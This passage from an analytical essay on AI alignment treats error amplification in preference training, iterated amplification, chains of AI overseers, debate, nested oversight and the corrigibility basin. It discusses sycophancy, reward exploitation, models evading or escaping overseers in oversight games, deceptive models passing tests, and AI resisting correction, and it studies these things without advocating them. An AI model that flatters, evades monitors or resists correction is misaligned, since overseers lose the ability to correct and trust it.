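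Rotation causes a separate problem when players learn in finite steps. Without a penalty, two players who learn continuously at the same speed should circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. A finite step follows a straight line along the tangent, so it ends slightly outside the circle. With a step size of 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per round and doubles in 139 rounds. This is true instability, so the distance will not shrink again with time.

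### Two convergence results from 2025

EGPO, the method of Zhou, Fazel and Du, corrects this outward drift with a trial step. It moves the model provisionally, measures the preferences at the new position, returns the model to where it was and uses the measurement to take the real step. In the circling game above, this turns growth of 0.5% per round into a decline of 0.5%.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges. Write π* for the equilibrium model and π for the current one. With exact preferences, after T updates,

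KL(π*‖π) ≤ (1 − ηβ)ᵀ × its starting value,

where η is the learning rate. This is much stronger than a promise about the long run. It limits every round, and the limit never exceeds the starting value, so by this measure EGPO cannot show transient growth. Noisy preferences add a constant to the limit, and the constant gets larger as the penalty β gets smaller.

The guarantees are weaker for the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π‖π*), and for the duality gap, which is how much a rival could gain against the current model. The bounds on both start much higher. The table gives the bounds for ten possible responses, β = 0.1 and the largest learning rate that the theorem allows.

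| Measure | Initial bound, as a multiple of the starting KL(π*‖π) | Updates until the multiple falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π*‖π) | 1 | 0 |
| KL(π‖π*) | 422 | about 1,270 |
| Duality gap | 2,084 | about 1,610 |

These multiples may reflect slack in the proof rather than real growth. In the paper's simulations with exact preferences and a separate parameter for each response, EGPO's duality gap fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

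The choice of measure still matters, because KL(π*‖π) gives little weight to responses that the equilibrium model almost never gives. If harmful responses are among these, a current model at divergence D may give them with a probability of up to about 1 − e⁻ᴰ. A divergence of 0.1 therefore allows harmful responses nearly 10% of the time. In the ten-response example, the bound takes about 485 updates to fall from 0.1 to 0.01, which still allows them 1% of the time. The guarantee holds at every round, but it only limits the divergence from the equilibrium, which can be small while the model still gives harmful responses.

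The proof also assumes a separate parameter for every possible response, and the learning rate it uses shrinks as the number of possible responses grows. With a million possible responses, far fewer than a language model has, the bound would take about 14 million updates to halve.

Tiapkin and colleagues study policies with shared parameters, which are closer to neural networks. They prove that simple self-play converges in the last iterate if the penalty is strong enough. Below that strength the process may be unstable, although they leave open whether the condition is necessary or only an artefact of their proof. To address this, they add a second penalty, for moving away from a recent version of the model. In the practical form, Nash Prox, this recent version is a moving average of past parameters.

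In a synthetic preference game with 25 random seeds, Tiapkin and colleagues found that the distance from equilibrium did not fall steadily under any of the methods they compared with Nash Prox, including EGPO. This is the closest thing to a direct observation of temporary worsening in Nash learning. It doesn't contradict the EGPO theorem, which covers a different measure and a simpler kind of model. It also doesn't establish transient growth, because rotation, noise and the limits of a neural network could each produce an uneven path. Telling these causes apart would require estimating the matrix near the equilibrium.

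Both groups also trained language models. Using the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, Nash Prox won 94% of comparisons against its starting model, 53% against one competing method and 56% against another. Zhou and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma 2 with six methods for ten epochs, or passes through the data, and reported the two best checkpoints for each method. The final epoch was among the best two for only one of the six. Some of the differences are small enough to be noise, but in practice researchers choose a good intermediate model, whereas the theorems describe the last one. Both studies used another language model as the judge in place of human annotators, and neither measured whether the intermediate models did anything harmful.

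### When the equilibrium itself is bad

Premise 4 can fail without any transient. Suppose annotators prefer a flattering response to a plain one 60% of the time, and the reference model flatters in 10% of its responses. At the equilibrium of the penalised game, the odds of flattery are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(0.1/β). The equilibrium model therefore flatters in 45% of its responses when β = 0.05 and in 94% when β = 0.02. Even if every convergence theorem holds, training will reliably converge to a model that flatters much more often than the reference model.

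Reward over-optimisation is the corresponding problem in standard RLHF. The reward model captures what people want imperfectly, and training eventually finds responses that score highly because of the reward model's errors. In an example with invented numbers, a reference model gives three kinds of response: poor ones (60%), good ones (39%) and ones that exploit a flaw in the reward model (1%). The reward model scores them 0, 2 and 4, but their true values are 0, 1 and −1. With a KL penalty of weight β, the model that maximises the penalised score multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(score/β) and then rescales.

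| 1/β | Good responses | Exploiting responses | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 1% | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 4% | 1.39 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 72% | 14% | 1.97 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 41% | 58% | 3.13 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 9% | 91% | 3.82 | −0.82 |

The rows can also stand for successive stages of an idealised training run without a penalty. The score rises throughout, but the true value rises only at first, as good responses replace poor ones, and then collapses as exploiting responses replace good ones. This is almost the reverse of transient growth, in which the middle of the path is worse than the end. Here the true value peaks partway through, so a developer who stopped then would do better than one who waited for convergence.

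In a repeated process, over-optimisation and transient growth can occur together. If the overseer's flaw in the example loop stayed at 1, misbehaviour would climb to 10 and remain there, as in over-optimisation against an unrepaired reward model. The loop recovers only because the developers keep removing the flaw. Over-optimisation can therefore produce the coupling, the strength with which a flaw turns into misbehaviour, while the repairs make that misbehaviour temporary. To separate the two explanations, developers could hold the reward model fixed and continue training. If misbehaviour disappears, the reward model was not sustaining it. If it persists until someone repairs the reward model, recovery depends on the repairs, and the question becomes how far misbehaviour climbs before they take effect.

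### What the GPT-4o update shows

OpenAI's sycophancy episode of April 2025 is the best-documented case of preference signals making a widely used model worse. The company's explanation fits a bad objective more closely than transient growth. OpenAI first wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It later added that users' ratings can favour agreeable responses. If so, the mixture of rewards had a more sycophantic optimum than before, and the model moved towards it.

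To explain the sycophancy as a transient, one would have to show that further training with the same rewards would have reduced it. Neither statement gives evidence of this. More training might even have increased it, because people who enjoy flattery give it a thumbs-up, and those ratings could then enter the next round of training. In the example loop, this kind of feedback from misbehaviour to the flaw made the loop unstable at a strength of only 0.02.

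The episode does show how easily a disturbance can escape detection. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy, and the safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. In terms of the example loop, the company measured misbehaviour along familiar directions, and the new flaw produced it along a different one.

OpenAI corrected the model by intervening from outside the training process. By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which removed much of the problem. It then rolled the update back fully. OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it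 can measure them only indirectly. Such a rule limits the behaviour of each released model directly, without relying on convergence.

### Applying the four conditions

The parts of preference training differ in which of the four conditions they meet.

| Process | Promise only about the long run? | Amplifying coupling? | Disturbance in an amplified direction? | Harmful or irreversible peak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
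| Heavy-ball method on a quadratic | No, the peak has a proved bound | Yes, proved | Yes, even from some balanced starts | Only if someone uses early parameters |
| EGPO with exact preferences | No, but the bound starts high for some measures | None by KL(π*‖π) | Unknown for other measures | Possible if harmful responses are rare at equilibrium |
| Self-play that converges only on average | Yes | Not required, since rotation is enough to cause trouble | Not required | Yes, if a bad intermediate model reaches users |
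| Repeated RLHF with releases | Yes, unless each release has its own limit | Plausible, because the reward model changes slowly | Plausible, since new reward signals can favour bad behaviour | Yes, if users receive each model |

The mathematical case for transient amplification in the optimiser is strong, but the danger is slight because developers rarely deploy a model in the middle of a run. Repeated RLHF poses a clear danger, but nobody appears to have measured how strongly a given flaw in a reward model amplifies misbehaviour over several rounds. An argument that repeated RLHF is safe therefore needs either that measurement or a separate limit on every model that reaches users.

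Another problem is that premise 1 assumes annotators' preferences are worth learning. When a response is too long or technical for annotators to judge, they may prefer whatever looks convincing. Proposed solutions give the judging to AI systems that people supervise only indirectly, which adds overseers to the loop and more places where a flaw can enter.

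## Iterated amplification and chains of AI overseers

Iterated amplification is a method for training a model on questions too hard for any person to answer or judge alone. A person answers each question with the help of copies of the current model, and developers then train the model to imitate the results. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to build up a training signal for such questions. Because each version of the model helps to teach the next, it can pass on its errors as well as its skills.

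### The algorithm and its first tests

One round has three steps:

1. The person splits a question into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers.
3. Developers train the model to give the combined answer directly.

At first the model answers at random, so it is no help to the person, and it can learn to answer only the questions the person can answer unaided. The person can then use it to answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns in turn, and the process repeats. If all goes well, the final model approximates the work of what Christiano and colleagues call an "exponentially large team" of copies of the person. If each question were split into three subquestions, ten levels deep, that team would have 59,049 members at the lowest level.

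Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five kinds of puzzle with known answers, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network. A simple program stood in for the person who splits up the questions. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for ordinary training. The experiments did not test whether people can usefully split up real problems.

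Each time harder puzzles were introduced, the model's accuracy on the hardest puzzles in its training so far dropped, then recovered. The test had become harder, which explains the drops more simply than transient growth does. Christiano and colleagues drew the helpers from a moving average of recent models instead of using the latest one, because early trials suggested that this made training more stable.

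### A fixed point and an invariant

Iterated amplification ideally ends at a fixed point, where the model alone gives the answers that the person would reach with its help. If every question splits into easier ones, the person can answer the easiest alone, and the model imitates the person's assisted answers perfectly, then the loop reaches the fixed point exactly, because each round extends the correct answers by one level of difficulty. In the linear approximation, errors at one level affect only the level above, so every eigenvalue is zero.

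Even with eigenvalues of zero, errors can grow from level to level. In the puzzle about repeated shuffles, each answer depends on two answers from the level below. If the model makes one new imitation error per thousand answers at every level, and any wrong subanswer makes the answer wrong, about 3% of its answers are wrong at level five and 64% at level ten. Christiano and colleagues observed a mild version of this. At each level, the person's stand-in, helped by the model, was slightly less accurate than the model was one level down, because it needed several correct subanswers at once.

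The safety argument depends on an invariant rather than on reaching the fixed point, which could take too many rounds. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) refers to "preserving benignity as an inductive invariant", where an agent is benign if it acts in accordance with our preferences.

If the invariant holds exactly and every model is benign, later rounds have no deviation to amplify, so transient growth cannot occur. But *Corrigibility* accepts that values may drift as models become more powerful, and relies on corrigibility, the subject of the next section, to limit that drift. The invariant then holds only approximately, and it matters how much later rounds amplify small violations.

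Suppose that each round adds a violation of at most 0.01 and multiplies the existing violation by at most L. The total after n rounds is then at most

0.01 × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

| Factor L | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 1.87 | no limit |

With several variables, L must be the largest factor by which one round can multiply the size of any violation, and the largest eigenvalue is not a safe substitute. In the example loop, using the eigenvalue of 0.8 would give a limit of 0.05 on the accumulated effect of new errors of 0.01 per round. But if those errors all enter the hidden flaw, misbehaviour settles at 0.5.

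### Two stable steps that are unstable together

Iterated amplification alternates between amplification and distillation. In amplification, a person relies on the model, so the model's flaws can affect the answers they produce together. In distillation, the model learns from those answers and can pick up their flaws. Each step can be stable by itself while the alternation is unstable, as in the example loop when its variables swapped roles every second round.

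Let m be the flaw in the model and v the flaw in the judgement of the person with the model's help. In this invented example, corrections halve both flaws at every step, but distillation also adds 2v to the model's flaw, and amplification adds 2m to the flaw in judgement. For the pair (m, v), the matrices are

- distillation: rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5)
- amplification: rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5).

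All the eigenvalues are 0.5. The table starts with a perfect model and a flaw of 1 in judgement.

| Step | Model flaw, distillation only | Model flaw, alternating | Judgement flaw, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (distillation) | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 (amplification) | 2 | 1 | 4.25 |
| 3 (distillation) | 1.5 | 9 | 2.1 |
| 4 (amplification) | 1 | 4.5 | 19.1 |
| 5 (distillation) | 0.6 | 40.4 | 9.5 |
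| 6 (amplification) | 0.4 | 20.2 | 85.5 |

The first two columns of figures start out alike, but amplification then turns the temporary flaw in the model into a larger flaw in judgement, which the next distillation passes back to the model. Multiplying the two matrices gives a matrix with rows (0.25, 1) and (1, 4.25), whose larger eigenvalue is 4.49. Flaws therefore grow about 4.5-fold with every pair of steps, and the system never recovers.

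This is true instability, but it is possible only because each step can temporarily amplify a flaw. If the coupling were below 0.75 instead of 2, each step would shrink every combination of flaws, and so would the alternation. Above 0.75, the alternation diverges. Developers who tested distillation and amplification separately could find that flaws fade in both and still miss the instability. They would need to test a complete round, or show that both steps shrink flaws in the same measure of distance.

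### Errors that grow along a chain

Other proposals use a chain of separate overseers. In recursive reward modelling, for example, reward models help train further reward models. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the result as a hierarchy in which human judgement ultimately supports every level. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), successively more capable reward models help train increasingly powerful systems.

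Suppose that in each round, every overseer in such a chain keeps half of its own error and takes in 0.6 of its predecessor's. Again the numbers are invented. If eₖ is the error of overseer k, then

eₖ(next) = 0.5eₖ + 0.6eₖ₋₁.

Influence runs only one way, so every eigenvalue is 0.5 however long the chain is. But if the source of the chain has a persistent error of 1, the first overseer takes in 0.6 at each step and removes half of its own error, so its error settles at 1.2. Each later overseer's error settles at 1.2 times that of the one before it.

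The table also shows a temporary error, which starts at 1 in the source and halves every round.

| Links from the source | Persistent error settles at | Temporary error peaks at | Rounds until the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.61 | 9 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 1.09 | 19 |
| 20 | 38 | 4.8 | 39 |
| 40 | 1,470 | 131 | 79 |

The temporary error eventually disappears from every overseer, so its rise along the chain is transient growth in the strict sense. This growth is easy to miss in a test with five overseers, because none would ever have an error above 0.61 and the developers might conclude that the chain suppresses errors. With 20 overseers, the last one's error would peak at nearly five times the original.

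Growth requires only that each overseer take in more than it removes, 0.6 against 0.5 here. The ratio between the two compounds with each link, so if haste reduced the removal rate to 0.4, a persistent error would grow 58-fold over ten links instead of sixfold. Rapidly fluctuating errors shrink instead. An error that changes sign every round falls to 0.4 of its size with each link, because the successive contributions largely cancel.

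### What happens in lines of cars

Traffic engineers have studied the same problem in vehicle platoons, lines of vehicles that automatically follow one another. A platoon is string stable if disturbances do not grow from vehicle to vehicle. *On Disturbance Propagation in Vehicular Platoons with Different Communication Ranges* (2022) notes that definitions of string stability differ, but all require that the effect of a disturbance not depend on the platoon's length. Ordinary stability, which requires only that the platoon eventually settle down, does not ensure this.

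Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven car models whose cruise control keeps a gap behind the car in front. They fitted equations to data from more than 1,200 miles of driving and found that all seven were string unstable at every setting they tested, meaning that disturbances grow as they pass from car to car. They then drove seven identical cars behind a lead car that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one ahead, and the 6 mph drop in speed grew to 25 mph by the last car. The drop grew by a factor of about 1.23 per car, close to the 1.2 in the invented chain.

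An earlier simulation of another car had suggested that a string-unstable system might still reduce some disturbances in platoons of up to 15 vehicles. As with the temporary error above, the behavior of a short platoon can be misleading about how a long one will behave.

Eigenvalues don't reveal the danger here either. Baldivieso and Veerman (2019), in *Stability Conditions for Coupled Autonomous Vehicles Formations*, point out that when vehicles respond unequally to those ahead and behind, the patterns of deviation are not perpendicular to one another. Transients can then grow exponentially with the number of vehicles, even in a platoon that is stable by the usual eigenvalue test. They consider such a platoon just as undesirable for traffic as an unstable one.

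One remedy is to give every vehicle information about the leader. *String stability of interconnected systems* (Darbha, 1997) reports that earlier engineers had proved that a platoon with fixed gaps is string unstable without this information, and that adding it restored stability. But *On Disturbance Propagation* cites a proof that string stability cannot be guaranteed with fixed gaps if the vehicles' communication range stays limited however long the platoon is.

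The equivalent for AI would be to connect every overseer to the people who started the chain. Suppose each overseer took in 0.3 of its predecessor's error and 0.3 of the people's, instead of 0.6 of its predecessor's. A persistent error in one overseer would then shrink to 0.6 of its size at each later link. A persistent error of 1 in the people's own judgement would still affect every overseer, but the resulting error in each would never exceed 1.5, however long the chain. However, developers build such chains because people cannot judge the hardest tasks, so the direct connection may be weakest on those tasks, where it is most needed.

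### Debate as an equilibrium argument

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is another way for a weak judge to supervise strong models. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which has won. Debate is meant to make honesty the best strategy at equilibrium, because a skilled opponent could point out any flaw in a false argument and the judge would only need to check that flaw.

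The equilibrium result for debate applies to debaters who have already learned to play well. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 steps, one of them wrong, and the judge has time to check only one. An opponent who picks a step at random exposes the error 1% of the time, while a perfect opponent always exposes it. The result does not limit how long debaters spend between these two levels of skill. If developers use verdicts from that period to train other models, the errors can persist after the debaters have improved.

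Unequal learning speeds could prolong the period of transient growth. Two copies of a model debating each other can learn at the same rate, but the judge may learn much more slowly. In the two-player calculation for preference training, harmless rotation became transient growth when one player learned more slowly than the other.

Theorists have also studied obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that is too hard to locate. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* cites 2024 guarantees for debate and a 2025 analysis of when recursive debate remains sound against such arguments. In September 2026, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* still described the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical, with little testing at scale. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites experiments in which weak language models could judge strong ones in some settings, but not when the capability gap was too large.

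### How likely is nested oversight to succeed?

In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimated how often this would work. The researchers had language models play games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from evading it. They rated the models in each role on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time. They then related these ratings to a public ranking of the models' general ability.

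Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table gives the calculated success rates when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the opponent tries to do | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge of the wrong answer | 51.7% |
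| Mafia | Hide among other players while eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is barely above the 50% that a judge would achieve by guessing. The models in the study are now old, but the calculation also shows how the number of steps matters. Suppose that skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, and that overseers have an advantage of a points over opponents of equal general ability. If n equal steps cover a total gap of g points, the chance that they all succeed is

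[1 / (1 + 10^((g/n − a)/400))]ⁿ.

For a gap of 500 points, this gives:

| Overseer's advantage | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 15% | 18% | 16% | 3% |
| 800 points | 85% | 92% | 93% | 88% |

Smaller steps make each contest easier for the overseer to win but add chances to fail. Nesting therefore helps most when overseers already have a clear advantage, but even then too many steps reduce the chance of success.

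Engels and colleagues also calculate how long developers could keep control if they had to repeat the whole process regularly and a single failure were permanent. With a 1% chance of failure each time, the chance of still being in control falls to half after 69 repetitions.

The experiments covered only single steps. Multiplying their success rates treats the steps as independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependencies between real steps could make errors compound or fade. The chain calculation above shows one way they could compound. An overseer that has inherited a flaw may be less able to detect the same flaw in its successor, so even after a successful step, the next step's chance of success may depend on flaws carried over from earlier ones.

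### Handing research to successive models

In the most ambitious version of the chain, AI systems align their successors. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers handing over virtually all of this work, along with strategic decisions, if developers have too little time to continue it themselves. It argues by induction that the first models need not be perfectly aligned or wise, as long as they are good enough to make their successors better at the same task. Each generation can then improve the next.

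Redwood Research calls the set of suitable starting points the "Basin of Good Deference". It is fairly confident that something like this exists, but says it is unclear how it works and how easily developers could reach it. Redwood Research also mostly sets aside scheming, in which a model hides its misalignment, as a problem for developers to solve separately. It recommends handing over to models only slightly above the minimum capability, partly because less capable models are easier to supervise.

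The induction can fail even if every generation has good intentions. Developers cannot reliably check work as open-ended as making future handovers go well, and a model may not know how much effort its successor's alignment needs. Competition also limits the time available. Redwood Research nonetheless puts the chance of success above 90% if the first handover goes well, even with only a modest lead over outside risks, such as one month. That estimate assumes that correction keeps up with new errors, and the same balance determines whether errors grow along the chain of overseers.

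Anthropic has tested automated alignment researchers, AI agents that carry out alignment research. The agents tended to exploit opportunities specific to the models and datasets they were given, so their methods might not work elsewhere. They also quickly settled on similar ideas unless Anthropic gave them different starting points. Both tendencies could weaken the induction, since a method that works on the current generation may fail on the next, and researchers with similar ideas may all overlook the failure.

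### Checks between the links

Developers can reply that they would inspect each overseer before letting it train another. This is a good reply, because checks that remove enough error stop the growth. In the invented chain, a persistent error grows 1.2 times per link, so a check at every link needs to remove only a sixth of it. A check every five links must remove 60%, and a check every ten must remove 84%. Between those checks, the error may grow to 2.5 or 6.2 times its size, respectively.

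A check also can't detect errors below a certain size. If it corrects only errors above 0.5, an error of 0.49 passes and grows to 3.0 over the next ten links. Similarly, in the platoon test, the last car's cruise control handed control back to the driver when the car fell below 25 mph, but by then the disturbance had grown fourfold.

Adding overseers does not necessarily improve oversight. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that if each judge sees only what the previous judge passes on, later judges cannot have more detailed information than earlier ones. A check can therefore reset an error only if it draws on evidence from outside the chain, such as an experiment or a person's direct examination of the work. Checks may also stop working as the models change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that failures may persist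 across successive models, and recommends testing whether oversight still works after each change to the improvement process.

Consistency checks take less effort, and Christiano and colleagues built one into their puzzles, where the program that stood in for the person returned a question mark when the model's subanswers conflicted. Such a check can catch errors that vary from one answer to another, but not a bias that all the copies share. A lasting bias is the kind of error that the chain amplifies most.

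## Corrigibility as a basin of attraction

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to help its overseers find and correct its faults. If every model in a chain has this disposition, each can help people repair the next, so early mistakes need not be fatal. Christiano's *Corrigibility* defines the term broadly to also include keeping people informed, helping them work out what they want, and making sure that later systems do the same.

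On the podcast Doom Debates, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished corrigibility from two weaker properties. One is that people can shut the system down, though it might still manipulate them. The other is that the system accepts changes, but only because it is too weak to resist, which is how Harms saw GPT-5, a 2025 model. Successfully correcting weak models is therefore poor evidence that stronger ones will accept correction.

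### Why an imperfect system might improve its successors

Christiano's argument, which dates from 2017, has five steps:

1. Developers can build an AI that acts on its overseers' short-term preferences, including their preference for an AI that they can correct.
2. Some of these preferences are easy to predict. Even a rough model of people is enough to know that they want the off switch to work and do not want to be deceived.
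3. Such an AI wants its successor to serve the overseers' real preferences. Even if it knows them only approximately, it knows that the overseers would want the approximation to improve.
4. A whole neighbourhood of imperfect AIs therefore moves towards the same basin of attraction.
5. Corrigibility eventually leads to aligned behaviour.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Christiano notes that agents generally prefer successors that share their own preferences. If an agent has a distorted version of its overseers' preferences, its successors will inherit the distortion and may add to it. In a feedback loop, the distortion would have an eigenvalue of 1 or more. A corrigible agent treats the distortion as a mistake to fix, so the eigenvalue should be below 1.

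The argument does not cover an AI that accepts correction only because it shares its overseers' long-term goals. Christiano warns that even a slight difference in goals could turn such an AI into their adversary.

Christiano compares corrigible systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, so a small misstep does little harm. This holds only if the systems do not "jump to a completely different part of the landscape" and any drift in their values is too small "to disrupt corrigibility". Christiano accepts that some small changes to a mind would make it lose its corrigibility, so developers have to build systems whose likely successors remain corrigible. Christiano describes the argument as "not at all formal".

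### When slight perturbations matter

Christiano writes that because corrigibility is a basin of attraction, we can "consider failures as discrete events rather than worrying about slight perturbations". A basin alone does not justify this, because every new generation of AI brings new errors. We could ignore slight perturbations only if we knew that no series of them could grow enough to carry the system out of the basin.

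Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Let u be an AI's misunderstanding of what its overseers want, and r its resistance to correction. Above r = 1 the AI starts to block corrections, so this is the edge of the basin. From one generation to the next,

u(next) = 0.9u

r(next) = 0.5r + 2u.

The first equation represents Christiano's mechanism, in which each AI helps remove a tenth of the misunderstanding. In the second, the remaining misunderstanding makes the next AI more resistant. The table gives the largest perturbation an initially perfect AI can undergo without r ever rising above 1.

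| What the perturbation increases | If it happens once | If it happens in every generation |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance, r | 1 | 0.5 |
| Misunderstanding, u | 0.33 | 0.025 |

A single misunderstanding of 0.03 never raises resistance above about 0.09. But if every generation adds another 0.03, resistance passes 1 in the 20th generation. This happens without any discrete failure, since every new error is the same size and the AI accepts every correction for the first 19 generations.

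Transient growth causes only part of this. Errors also accumulate because each generation removes just a tenth of the misunderstanding. A normal loop with the same eigenvalues, 0.9 and 0.5, would tolerate new errors of up to 0.1 per generation in any direction. The coupling between misunderstanding and resistance cuts that limit to a quarter of its value.

Christiano's conclusion is therefore right if new errors are small enough or if misunderstanding has little effect on resistance. His 2017 argument includes no estimate of either quantity.

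### Does something pull back every deviation?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the attractor exists. A network with a million parameters can drift in a million directions, and something has to correct the drift in each one. If each correction independently had a 99.999% chance of working, the chance that all million worked would be about 1 in 22,000.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that the pulls are not independent. Nobody doubts that 1 + 1 = 2 because the sum must also differ from 3, 4 and every other number, since one proof covers all those cases. Similarly, a capable AI that wants to stay corrigible will avoid any change that would make it less so, and this single reason applies to all the pulls.

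Byrnes answered that an AI cannot foresee how its own learning will change it. In one example, an AI studies its supervisor to serve her better and realises how much she loves her best friend. The AI comes to care about the friend too. It still obeys the supervisor, except that it will not help her harm the friend. This exception may never matter in practice, but the AI would resist attempts to remove it.

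Shah saw this as a general difficulty in keeping any goal stable. Byrnes agreed, but had understood the basin argument as a solution to it. The example also suggests how the coupling in the calculation above could arise, since a change in how the AI understands people leads it to resist correction.

The exchange distinguished a stable attractor from a broad one. A fully corrigible AI might undo any drift, but an almost corrigible AI might still refuse to become fully corrigible. Byrnes imagined an AI that does whatever its supervisor wants unless this would wipe out the frogs of the Amazon. It would pass nearly every test of corrigibility but work against anyone who tried to remove the exception.

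Ordinary training cannot easily supply the missing pull toward corrigibility. It improves whatever the training score measures, and Byrnes points out that a corrigible AI and a deceptive one can earn the same score by taking the same actions.

This objection does not depend on transient growth, because it concerns whether deviations return at all. Checking each direction separately would not settle it. Suppose there are two traits, and in each generation a trait's deviation becomes half its previous value plus 0.6 times the other trait's previous deviation. A deviation of 1 in either trait alone shrinks at first, to a Euclidean norm of 0.78. But equal deviations in both traits grow by 10% every generation, so they never return to zero.

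### Do human values have a basin too?

In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Wei Dai (2022) considered the overseers' errors rather than the AI's. People can be wrong about their own values, for example by giving too much weight to a current ideology or refusing to hear arguments against it. If the overseers are wrong in this way, they and a corrigible AI would together pursue a distorted version of what the overseers really value.

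A good outcome also requires human values to have a broad basin of attraction. Dai argues that if they do, an AI that tried to learn human values directly would benefit from it too, and corrigibility would lose part of its advantage.

One reply to Dai was that the basin may be thin in some directions and thick in others, so people might stay inside it if they were careful enough. Another was that a corrigible AI is at least less likely to lock in a wrong guess. Dai still worried that overseers with bad habits of judgement could lock in their mistakes through a corrigible AI. By Dai's generous estimate, the equivalent of three full-time researchers were studying such questions in relation to AI risk.

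Dai's objection is about where the loop settles, so it would apply even if every deviation shrank steadily. Transient growth would add another problem, because people could make irreversible decisions while an AI's influence had temporarily made their judgement much worse.

### When testing stops finding faults

In practice, much of the pull towards corrigibility would come from engineers who test an AI, find faults and fix them. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen (2025) expects this process to stop before it reaches the most serious faults.

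Gillen compares developing a corrigible AI to building a new kind of cargo ship with only a lake to test it on. The builders can fix every leak they find, but the ship will have to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. To prepare for that, they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. AI developers have no comparable theory of how an AI will change once it has helped run ten large research projects and redesigned itself along the way.

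Training also makes it hard to tell whether a fault has been fixed or hidden. When developers train a model against examples of a bad behaviour, the behaviour goes away, but its cause may remain. Suppose that a model has 100 faults and tests can reveal 80 of them. Each round, the developers train against half of the faults that tests can still reveal, which fixes four in five of them and hides the rest. After ten rounds the tests find almost nothing, but the number of hidden faults has risen from 20 to about 36.

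Hidden faults have an eigenvalue of 1 in this process, because nothing shrinks them. Gillen's objection therefore challenges the claim of convergence and does not depend on transient growth.

In the discussion that followed, one reader suggested that an AI could report a problem that had only started to affect it. Gillen accepted this was possible but expected most such changes to be abrupt, as when someone thinks about a habit for the first time and immediately stops endorsing it. Another reader pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages. If an AI's goals changed that slowly, overseers would have more time to notice.

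Others expected a more capable AI to do more of the correcting itself, so that progress could continue beyond the limits of human ability. Gillen thinks that for most of the important changes, the AI would be guessing about future conditions, as the researchers are. An AI that deferred to people only because it was unsure what they wanted would also defer less as it learned more. One reader replied that strong enough evidence could always reopen the question of what people want. But Gillen wants an AI that stays correctable even if its designers made a mistake in how it learns.

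Christiano considered a similar worry in 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on corrigibility, had warned that an AI might seem corrigible while it was less capable than people, then behave very differently when it became more intelligent and reconsidered the same principle. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape how the AI reasoned, so he did not expect the AI to consider it explicitly as a principle.

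### Near misses and large redesigns

Harms had built a research programme, Corrigibility As Singular Target (CAST), around a similar basin. Corrigibility would be the AI's only goal, and Harms expected almost-corrigible systems to help their creators make them fully corrigible. After conversations with Gillen and others, Harms still prefers this target to the alternatives but thinks the image of a basin hides how hard it would be to reach.

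One reason is that "almost corrigible" describes how close a model's behaviour is to full corrigibility, while developers change its parameters or design. A model that behaves almost corrigibly may have a very different design from a fully corrigible one, and making it fully corrigible could require a new architecture. Conversely, a small change to the parameters may greatly alter how corrigible a model is. "Small" is also ambiguous, since changing each of a billion parameters by only 0.001 moves a model by about 32 in Euclidean distance.

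CAST also relied on deliberate and possibly large changes between versions. Harms now sees a big chance that such changes would take the AI out of the basin. A redesign of this kind is the jump that Christiano's picture excludes, rather than transient growth, and it could happen in a single step.

The point about distance bears on transient growth because the measure has to reflect the harm, as with weighted distances. Here it should measure how close the AI is to resisting correction, regardless of how far its parameters have moved.

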